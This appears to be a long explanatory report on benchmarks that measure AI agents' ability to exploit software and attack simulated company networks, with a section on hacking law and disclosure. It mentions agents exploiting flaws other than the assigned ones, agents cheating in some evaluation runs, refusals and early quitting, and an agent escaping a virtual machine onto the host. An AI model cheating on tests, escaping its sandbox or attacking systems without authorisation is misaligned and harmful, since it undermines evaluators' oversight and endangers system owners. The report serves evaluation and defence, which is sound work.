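Scores from ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) and ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues) differ greatly, even for the same model and the same engine, V8. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench, but on only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym's V8 tasks with the defences on. Neither percentage is a general success rate against V8, because the test conditions differed. ExploitBench provided the patch and counted the best of three runs. ExploitGym withheld the patch, and many of its flaws came from a fuzzer and may be impossible to exploit.

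Lee and Brumley argue that their design needs no extra test of whether the agent used the intended flaw. But they describe running the checks for memory access and code execution on the vulnerable version of V8, and an old version may contain other flaws that would earn the same score. Agents have the patch, which probably steers most of them towards the intended flaw.

### Why ExploitGym adds a judging agent

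In ExploitGym, agents often captured the flag by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but Wang and colleagues counted only 120 of them (57%) as successes. Mythos Preview captured 226, of which they counted 157. In the remaining cases the agent had still run code without authorisation, so the flag check had worked correctly, but it did not identify which flaw the agent had used.

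Usually, the agent switched because it noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one while studying the code. Less often, it decided the assigned flaw was unexploitable and looked for another elsewhere in the program, using fuzzing in a few runs.

Wang and colleagues therefore have a second agent judge each run that captured a flag. This judge receives the full transcript, the task materials and every file the first agent produced. It decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw, and is also meant to reject copies of known public exploits. Wang and colleagues prefer this stricter count because it tests every model on the same problem, and because defenders often want to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

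The raw flag count is arguably the better measure of danger, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. Mythos Preview captured flags on 25.2% of the targets and GPT-5.5 on 23.4%, a much smaller gap than between their official scores. However, the targets were old software, and the agents may have learned some of the other flaws in training, so some of the extra flags may not represent discoveries.

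To measure how often the language-model judges were wrong, two of the researchers independently classified 59 successful runs and dropped one that both were unsure about. They decided that 30 of the other 58 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. GPT-5.5, judging in OpenAI's Codex tool, agreed with them on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6, judging in Claude Code, agreed on 56 and wrongly credited two runs that had used unrelated flaws. With a sample this small, even a judge that made no mistakes could have a true error rate of up to about 5%.

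For the five models whose runs Anthropic did not carry out, both judges examined all 313 captured flags. They agreed on 294, and human reviewers settled the other 19. One of the judges, GPT-5.5, had captured 210 of the 313 flags itself, which might have biased its judgments, but the second judge and the human reviewers make a large effect unlikely.

Only the Claude judge, the one that made mistakes, checked the runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs it should have rejected, or 7%. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false, too few to erase its lead over GPT-5.5. However, two mistakes are not enough to estimate the rate reliably, and a second judge on these runs would have been worth the expense.

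Lee and Brumley object to model judges in general because their verdicts depend on the model and can vary between readings of the same run. But no simple program can decide which flaw a long and unfamiliar exploit relied on. Evaluators also need help reading transcripts for other purposes, such as finding runs in which the agent cheated. In a British government study, agents cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CAISI recommends using AI tools to review transcripts, since people can't read everything and spot checks may miss rare behaviour.

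### ExploitGym's results in May 2026

The table gives the results that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with safeguards disabled. The target's defences were off except in the column marked otherwise. For that column, the team re-ran only the tasks that the agent had already solved. The last column is calculated from the paper's average cost per task.

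| Model | Flags captured | Successes out of 898 | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Successes with defences on | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 (17.5%) | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 (13.4%) | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 (6.0%) | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 (1.7%) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $1,303 |
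| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 (1.3%) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 (0.8%) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 (0.4%) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,435 |

Mythos Preview solved 20.6% of the userspace tasks and 20.5% of the V8 tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 13.7% and 14.6%, respectively. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than userspace software. Both models solved fewer V8 tasks, but there are nearly three times as many userspace tasks. Similar percentages don't prove equal difficulty either, because the two sets may contain different shares of unexploitable flaws.

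The kernel tasks divide the models more clearly. Only GPT-5.5, with 22 successes, and Mythos Preview, with 12, solved more than one. Wang and colleagues explain that kernel flaws are hard to exploit because many processes share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout hard to predict, because many of the flaws depend on timing the attacker can't fully control, and because a crash gives little information about what went wrong. When the team turned the defences on, GPT-5.5 still succeeded on 8 of its kernel tasks and Mythos Preview on 3. GPT-5.5 also kept 10 of its 71 successes in userspace programs and 3 of its 27 in V8. Across the whole benchmark, Mythos Preview solved 5.0% of tasks with the defences on and GPT-5.5 solved 2.3%.

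Some of the low scores reflect behaviour as well as skill. Even with the companies' filters disabled, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23 because of their training. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 partly because it gave up early. Only Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that instructions tailored to a model could raise its score.

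### What one success costs

Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per task on average. Trying all 898 tasks therefore cost about $31,000, or about $259 for each of the 120 successes.

This is far more than the $23 that an average successful GPT-5.5 run cost, because it includes the cost of failed runs. The difference can be much larger for weaker models. GLM-5.1 had the cheapest successful runs, at $3.75, but so few runs succeeded that the cost per success, including failures, was about $1,435. GPT-5.5 cost the most per task but the least per success among models with published costs.

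The $259 figure is an average over a large collection of flaws, most of which GPT-5.5 failed to exploit within its budget, so an attacker couldn't choose any program and expect to get an exploit for that amount. The figure also leaves out human work, such as preparing the targets. Exploits cost considerably more under harder conditions. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws come to about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws on which the model ran its own code.

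### How limits, harnesses and retries move a score

The two-hour limit in ExploitGym cut off GPT-5.5 in 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 24%. To test the effect of more time, Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau. A short limit therefore makes the gap between a strong model and a weak one look smaller than it is.

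Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time, because a time limit penalises models whose providers respond slowly. They point out that some models in ExploitGym made about eight times as many calls per task as others. Much of that spread comes from Opus 4.7, which made the fewest calls because it usually quit long before the limit. Calls per minute varied less, from about 2.1 for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5. That difference is still enough to affect a comparison, but turns aren't an equal measure of effort either, because some models write about three times as much per turn as others.

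Evaluators can also limit tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, argues that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its own set of narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. A test that stopped at 1 million would have recorded all of them as failures. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before each action. On a 300-task sample of *CyberGym*, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

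The same change to a harness can help one model and harm another. Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders that told an agent to submit what it had or to continue if it tried to stop early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8 and had about three times as many connection failures that ended its runs early. When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex instead of the standard harness, it earned the one mark it had lacked, for running its own code, but only on one flaw. The average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10.

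Repeated attempts can raise a score more than any of this. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task and makes *k* independent attempts, it fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so an agent that fails a task 70% of the time will usually solve it at least once in five tries.

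The formula applies to a single task, and putting a benchmark's average score into it gives the wrong answer. In the original CVE-Bench results, as *CyberEvolver* lists them, agents with a description of the flaw solved 7% of tasks with one attempt and 12.5% with five, while the formula would predict 30% with five. The benchmark has 40 tasks, so 12.5% is five tasks. If the 7% is an average over the same attempts, the agents succeeded in 14 of 200 attempts, which means they solved those five tasks more than half the time and never solved the other 35. Retrying helps a lot, but only with tasks that an agent can sometimes solve.

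An attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program can fail many times, so the best of several attempts is the relevant score. The chance of success on the first attempt matters more against a live system, because a failed attempt may alert its owner. ExploitGym reports only one attempt per task, so its results don't show how much Mythos Preview's 17.5% would rise with five attempts. Pooling the results of different models gives some idea of the room for improvement. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had only 91 successes in common, and 190 tasks (21%) were solved by at least one of the seven models within the two-hour limit.

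## Simulated company networks

In ExploitGym, an agent attacks one program that has one known flaw. After exploiting a program, a real intruder often still has to reach valuable data on another machine behind other logins. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks that test whether an agent can do this. The best-documented ones belong to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has published results from three.

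### Why single tasks miss planning

The security company Irregular calls an exercise on a single problem an "atomic task". According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a full attack consists of many such tasks and can take an expert weeks or months. AISI notes that an attack may involve dozens of steps across several machines.

A long chain of steps can fail even if every step is easy. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability *p*, gets one try at each, and needs all *n* of them. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack with probability

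*p*ⁿ

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 32-step task about 19% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable completes it about 52% of the time. The two would score nearly the same on a test of single tasks.

Real agents can go back and try again, so the formula is only a rough guide. But trying again requires abilities that single tasks hardly test. Suppose the tool library's website shared a network with an office computer and a membership database. An agent that had broken into the website would have to choose where to go next, remember what it had already tried, and notice when an earlier mistake had left it stuck. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to order tasks, follow a branching plan, or fix errors they caused.

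Scores on single tasks can be a poor guide to how a model will perform on a simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on single network-attack tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and its GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The comparison is loose because Irregular and AISI used different tasks and conditions. A score of 100% also can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

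### The Last Ones

AISI often gets access to a new model for only a short time before its release. Ghanem gives this as one reason the institute decided early on to rely on automated tests, which need no expert to guide the model. In a range, the agent can likewise attack the network unattended for hours or days.

The institute's first published range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the main stages as reconnaissance (finding out what is on the network), exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement (getting from one machine to another) and reverse engineering. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps and grouped these into 9 milestones, so a run that stops halfway still gets a partial score. AISI estimates that the whole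 attack would take a person 20 hours.

The agent works from a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools, and uses a simple harness. It can use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the 2.5 million that AISI allows for a single task when it compares models over time. No model can keep a record that long in its working memory, so the harness condenses it during the run. The agent can then lose track of a detail it found many hours earlier, which is rarely a problem in a short puzzle.

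Testers also need to restore the network before each run. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress another model had already made on the same systems, saving time and money. A score from a network in that state would partly reflect the earlier model's work.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for much of that lead. If each counted as 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18. Mythos Preview had succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, so it was much less reliable at completing a whole attack than at solving single hard problems.

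AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to do better with a higher limit. The range was an easy target in some respects, because the agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the test couldn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

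### Cooling Tower

The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* says the goal is to disrupt a power plant's control software. The attack has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models took longer to complete it than The Last Ones, which has 32. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since designers can divide an attack as finely as they like.

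Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April after getting stuck in the network's ordinary office systems. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Any long chain of steps has this problem, because an early failure leaves the later steps untested. Evaluators could test the later steps by starting some runs further along the chain, although those runs would not test the whole attack.

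AISI later received a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but, as Developments Today reports, failed Cooling Tower.

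Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while others used a stronger one. Both versions had the same name, which caused confusion about how good the model was. A score is hard to interpret unless the tester states which version produced it.

### What ten runs can establish

One complete run is enough to prove that a model can finish a range. Ten runs are far too few to measure how often it would do so. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

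(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in ten runs give 0.36 ± 0.25, so the model's true rate of completing the range might be anywhere from roughly 11% to 60%.

The interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 in 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview may well be better, but its results on The Last Ones don't prove it. If nine successes fell at random among 20 runs, ten for each version, one version would lead by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do, and this is further evidence of a real improvement. Likewise, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview may differ considerably in ability even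 though both completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Failed runs also leave a model's success rate uncertain. AISI ran several older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, only five times each with the full token budget. A model that fails all five runs could still have an underlying success rate of up to 43%. A rate that high is unlikely here, because these models completed fewer steps on average than Opus 4.6, which averaged only half the attack. Step counts are useful because even failed runs add information.

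Adding runs narrows the confidence interval slowly. With 12 successes in 40 runs, it would still stretch from 18% to 45%, and each run on The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens. More runs on the same network also can't show how a model would do on a different one, because the interval only covers chance variation between repeated runs of the same test. AISI had only two cyber ranges when it published its trend estimates, and it based those estimates on its narrower tasks.

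### Zero Energy

By the spring of 2026, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. It built a series of harder ranges, and the hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, a US security company that had also helped design and build the earlier ranges. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture.

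Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. As Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network has separate areas for ordinary business, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and *endpoint protection* software watches for suspicious activity and can block it. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but has no login. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area, and it gets no other guidance.

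The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a route through the network for the agent to find, but they left none in Zero Energy, so an agent has to discover a weakness they missed or didn't know how to remove. This makes the task more like a real attack, but it also meant nobody could be sure beforehand that the range was solvable. If every model had failed, AISI wouldn't have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. Partial credit is also harder to award because there is no fixed list of steps to count.

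AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two of the three OpenAI models AISI tested solved the range in every completed run. The times and costs below are medians, and the last column gives the Wilson interval.

| Model | Runs solved | Time per solve | Cost per solve | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 76–100% |
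| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 74–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would give 11 successes in 12 runs, which would hardly change the conclusion. The intervals are still consistent with either model failing one time in five. But if GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, had a similar number of attempts, the gap between it and the other two models is far too large to be chance.

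GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed to solve the range, but its failure is less conclusive than the other models' success. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long and cost about 40% as much as the other. These figures also depend on how fast OpenAI's servers respond and what the company charges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

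*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Thesis9 observes that the five months of human work that some coverage compared with those five hours were spent building the range, not attacking it. A fair comparison with people would need skilled attackers working on the same network under the same conditions. AISI says it can't put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

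AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours, too long to fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several of them at the same time. Evaluators who want more than a few runs before a model's release need several copies of the network, and the copies must be identical for the results to be comparable.

The agents' methods surprised AISI as much as the result. The agents formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, built or repaired their own tools, and combined what they learned on different systems. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. However, those ranges contained planted routes, so agents had less need for original research. The models have clearly improved, but the change in the test may explain part of the change in behaviour.

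### What made Zero Energy easier than intended

A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. They still had no login details, but they began like an attacker who already had a foothold inside, as in the earlier ranges. The results therefore don't show that either Astra model can get into such a network from outside. The range still wasn't easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never solved it.

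The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or shut the agent out during a run that might last two days. The implications for attacks on real companies depend partly on how well agents can avoid detection, which Zero Energy didn't measure. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but improved more clearly on the other skills. The gap between the two models might therefore be smaller on a range with active defenders.

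Zero Energy also lacked some standard protections. AISI had turned off a set of Windows features that isolate sensitive data such as login secrets, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems were also missing updates released from September 2026 onwards, although the test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy had these gaps and there is no agreed point at which a network counts as hardened.

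The network was smaller than most companies' networks and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. It also had no real employees and no old, neglected systems. A real network could be harder to attack because an intruder would have more machines to search, or easier because there would be more ways in, including people who can be tricked.

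AISI ran all three models with safeguards disabled. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that it tightened the safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help before launch. The 12 successes therefore don't show what the public could get the released version to do.

Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might all have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It therefore describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' general ability, but not for their ability to break in from outside, because of the unintended foothold. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range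 by starting some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

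## Why attacking a test target is lawful

The agents that solved Zero Energy broke into a simulated company's network and gained control of its research computers. Doing this to a real company would be a serious crime in most countries. It was lawful here because AISI had built the network and permitted the agents to attack it. Hacking laws mostly ban access that the person in charge of a computer has not permitted, rather than particular techniques, so the same commands can be legal on one machine and criminal on another. The details differ between countries, and a tester with a real case needs a lawyer.

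### What the statutes prohibit

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven categories of conduct that the act prohibits. The one closest to an ordinary break-in is obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly any computer connected to the internet, whether or not it has special protection.

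The British equivalent is the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Two European texts set minimum standards that countries write into their own criminal law. The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) covers attacks on information systems. The second text is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2022). The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can join the treaty.

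| Law | Basic offence | What makes the access illegal | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act | Accessing a protected computer and obtaining information from it | It is "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" | Intends the access |
| UK Act | Making a computer perform any function in order to reach a program or data | The person neither controls such access nor has consent from someone who does | Intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised |
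| EU directive | Accessing an information system by infringing a security measure | Neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised it, or national law forbids it | Intends the access |
| Budapest Convention | Accessing all or part of a computer system | It is "without right" | Intends the access; countries may also require a dishonest purpose |

The basic UK offence carries up to two years in prison. The basic US offence carries up to one year, or five in some cases, such as when the offender acted for commercial advantage. In both countries an attack can be a crime even if it fails.

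The differences can matter on the tool library website, where one page doesn't check whether visitors may see its contents. A stranger who deliberately opened that page to read the administrator's records would probably commit the UK offence. It is less clear whether this would be an offence under the EU directive, because the page arguably has no security measure to infringe. However, member states may pass stricter laws than the directive requires.

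The UK Act has the most precise rule on consent. It refers to access "of the kind in question", so permission for one kind of access doesn't extend to another. A member of the tool library may look at their own bookings but not at the administrator's records on the same site. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, such as taking a website offline. Consent to such an act must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done.

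The US Act defines "exceeds authorized access" but not "authorization", so the courts have had to work out what "authorization" means. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a purpose that was not allowed. The ruling narrowed the Act to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

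All four texts allow for testing with permission, and the Budapest Convention addresses it directly. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty confirms that access authorised by the owner, including for security testing, is not a crime, and neither is an authorised test that seriously disrupts the system. CVE-Bench can therefore count a crashed website as a successful attack without anyone breaking the law. The preamble to the EU directive also rules out criminal liability for anyone a company assigns to test its security.

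A tester who attacks their own machine needs no research exemption, because the offence requires acting without permission and the tester has permission.

### The same program on two computers

Suppose the tool library had installed a free reservation program that hundreds of other libraries use, instead of writing its own website. A tester downloads an old version with a known flaw, installs it on a laptop and fills it with invented members. The tester controls the laptop, that copy of the program and all the data, and may attack them or let an agent do it.

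A library in another town still runs the same old version on its own server. The same exploit would work there, but the tester needs the library's consent because the library controls access to that server. This is true even though the program is free and the flaw is listed in a public catalogue. The program's developers couldn't give permission either, because they don't control the server.

According to the Explanatory Report, anyone who maintains a public website consents to other web users accessing it. That consent covers opening the pages offered to the public, but it would be hard to argue that it also covers getting past a login.

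A company can consent to an attack by hiring testers under a contract that lists the systems, dates and methods. It can also run a *bug bounty* programme, in which it pays outsiders for reporting flaws and publishes rules about what they may attack. The vulnerabilities in BountyBench came from such programmes. Owners can only consent for what they control, so a company that invites testers to attack its website can't give them permission to attack its email provider or its customers.

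Most benchmark designers avoid these complications by running the target themselves. They can authorize attacks only on their own systems, so isolation has to keep the agent within those systems for legal as well as technical reasons.

### Researchers who have no consent

Security researchers often want to examine systems belonging to people they have never dealt with. Intending to report what they find does not give them authorisation, so their protection has to come either from prosecutors who choose not to bring charges or from a defence written into the law.

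In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act where the evidence shows good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. It doesn't protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner.

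A charging policy is weaker than a legal defence. The department can change it without Congress, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' hacking laws. It also doesn't stop private lawsuits. The US Act lets victims sue if, for example, their losses reach $5,000 within a year, and those losses can include the cost of investigating the incident. A company could reach that figure by paying consultants for a few days' work, even if the researcher had damaged nothing.

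European law largely lets individual countries decide whether uninvited hacking to find security gaps is lawful. The preamble to the EU directive urges governments to make it legally possible to detect and report such gaps, but doesn't create a defence. According to the Explanatory Report to the Budapest Convention, some countries had chosen narrower offences partly because uninvited hacking had sometimes exposed weaknesses that needed fixing. The treaty allows them to keep those offences.

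The UK has no general defence for good-faith research. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly connecting his research with WannaCry, a 2017 outbreak of malicious software. Campaigners have pressed for a change since 2020. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected a proposed amendment, saying it could create a loophole for criminals.

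The government changed its position in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who met certain safeguards. Two months later, a parliamentary committee debated *New Clause 18* (TheyWorkForYou) together with a proposal that would have required ministers to review the merits of such a defence. In May 2026 the government announced that it would update the Computer Misuse Act through a new National Security Bill. In *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign called this a turning point but wanted to see whether the defence would be clear and workable.

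People who had seen the plans were less hopeful. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the defence would apply only to scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming it was real or finding out how serious it was. They would also need to be British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which only about 300 of the country's nearly 70,000 cybersecurity workers held.

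The rule about stopping would make the defence useless for work on exploits. A researcher who noticed that a page on a library's website seemed to lack a permission check would have to report it without confirming that the check was missing, and system owners routinely want proof before they act on a report. The government reasonably worries that a broad defence would let malicious hackers claim to be doing research when caught, but this is a better argument for demanding evidence of good faith than for excluding nearly everyone. Industry representatives point out that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals.

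The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal. The promised bill was also meant to create court orders restricting cybercriminals' behaviour, and *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that police chiefs were still calling for these orders in July. By August, Parliament had passed the *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, but the official text of the Computer Misuse Act that month still contained no defence for good-faith research.

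The legal scholar Guinchard thinks that the technical and legal meanings of "authorisation" don't match, and that research should be judged by whether it was necessary and proportionate rather than whether it was authorised. Guinchard therefore proposes a public interest defence in national laws and international agreements. This defence would help a researcher who wanted to check whether a flaw affected other people's live systems. It would make little difference to most benchmarks, because their designers already have permission to attack the target.

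### Licences, tools, cloud providers and models

Authorisation under hacking law only determines whether the tester may attack the target. Others may still restrict how the tester uses the software, the exploit, the rented computer or the model.

Open-source licences let anyone run and modify a program, which is one practical reason that CVE-Bench, CyberGym and ExploitGym use open-source targets. Commercial licences often forbid reverse engineering. Breaching such a licence is normally a civil matter, but US copyright law also restricts bypassing digital locks on software. The Library of Congress has made an exemption for good-faith security research, but must renew it every three years.

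**Attack tools.** An exploit written for a test could also work on a stranger's computer, and several laws restrict making or sharing such tools. The Budapest Convention's drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought this would make prosecution almost impossible. They also rejected covering every tool that someone intends to misuse. According to the Explanatory Report, they compromised by covering tools designed or adapted *primarily* for committing an offence, and only if the person also intends to use them for one. The Convention expressly excludes tools for authorised testing.

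The UK Act also makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing it is likely to be used in a hacking offence, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. A benchmark designer who publishes working exploits for software that many people haven't updated therefore has to think about who will download them. Reviewing each request by hand, as OpenCyberRange does for PostExploitBench, gives the supplier better grounds for believing the files won't be misused. The US Act has no equivalent ban on hacking tools in general, although it prohibits trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.

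**Cloud terms.** A tester who rents a server controls the software on it but not the provider's hardware or network. Amazon Web Services lets customers test their own systems on many of its services without asking first, but it restricts simulated denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a system. Denial of service is one of the eight goals in CVE-Bench, so a tester would have to check the provider's rules before running the benchmark on a rented server. The distinction between the tester's software and the provider's hardware is especially important for ExploitGym's kernel tasks, each of which runs in a virtual machine. The tester can authorise an agent to take over the virtual machine, but an agent that then broke out and took control of the physical computer underneath would be attacking the cloud provider.

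**Model access.** AI companies' terms commonly prohibit unauthorised hacking, but their filters may also block authorised tests because it is hard to determine automatically who owns a target. In *trusted-access* programmes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, companies relax some restrictions for security professionals who verify their identity and sometimes explain their work. For ExploitGym, AI companies arranged access to their models without the usual filters.

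Such approval covers only the use of the model. OpenAI can't authorise an attack on a library's server. A tester who has been through a strict verification process might easily assume that the approval covers more than it does.

### What happens when a test finds a new flaw

An agent attacking an old copy of a program may discover a previously unknown flaw that is still in the current version. The discovery is lawful if the tester controls the copy. However, the tester needs other people's consent to try the flaw on their systems to see how many are affected.

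The usual next step is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder privately tells the software's maintainers about the flaw and gives them time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. This is mostly a professional custom rather than a duty under hacking laws. Many researchers allow 90 days, a period that Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, helped make standard. The maintainers release a corrected version and may request a CVE number. The finder can then publish an account, preferably after users have had time to install the update.

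The CyberGym team had 34 zero-days to report, nine from its benchmark runs and 25 from a separate experiment in which agents searched current software without a description of any flaw. The team didn't need the maintainers' permission to look for the flaws because it ran the tests on its own copies of the software.

Reporting the flaws took more work than forwarding the agents' output. Many of the crashing inputs triggered the same flaws, so sending every one would have made the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, repeat a lot of work. A useful report also needs evidence that the problem is real and instructions for reproducing it. An agent can draft these, but a person should check them before sending the report.

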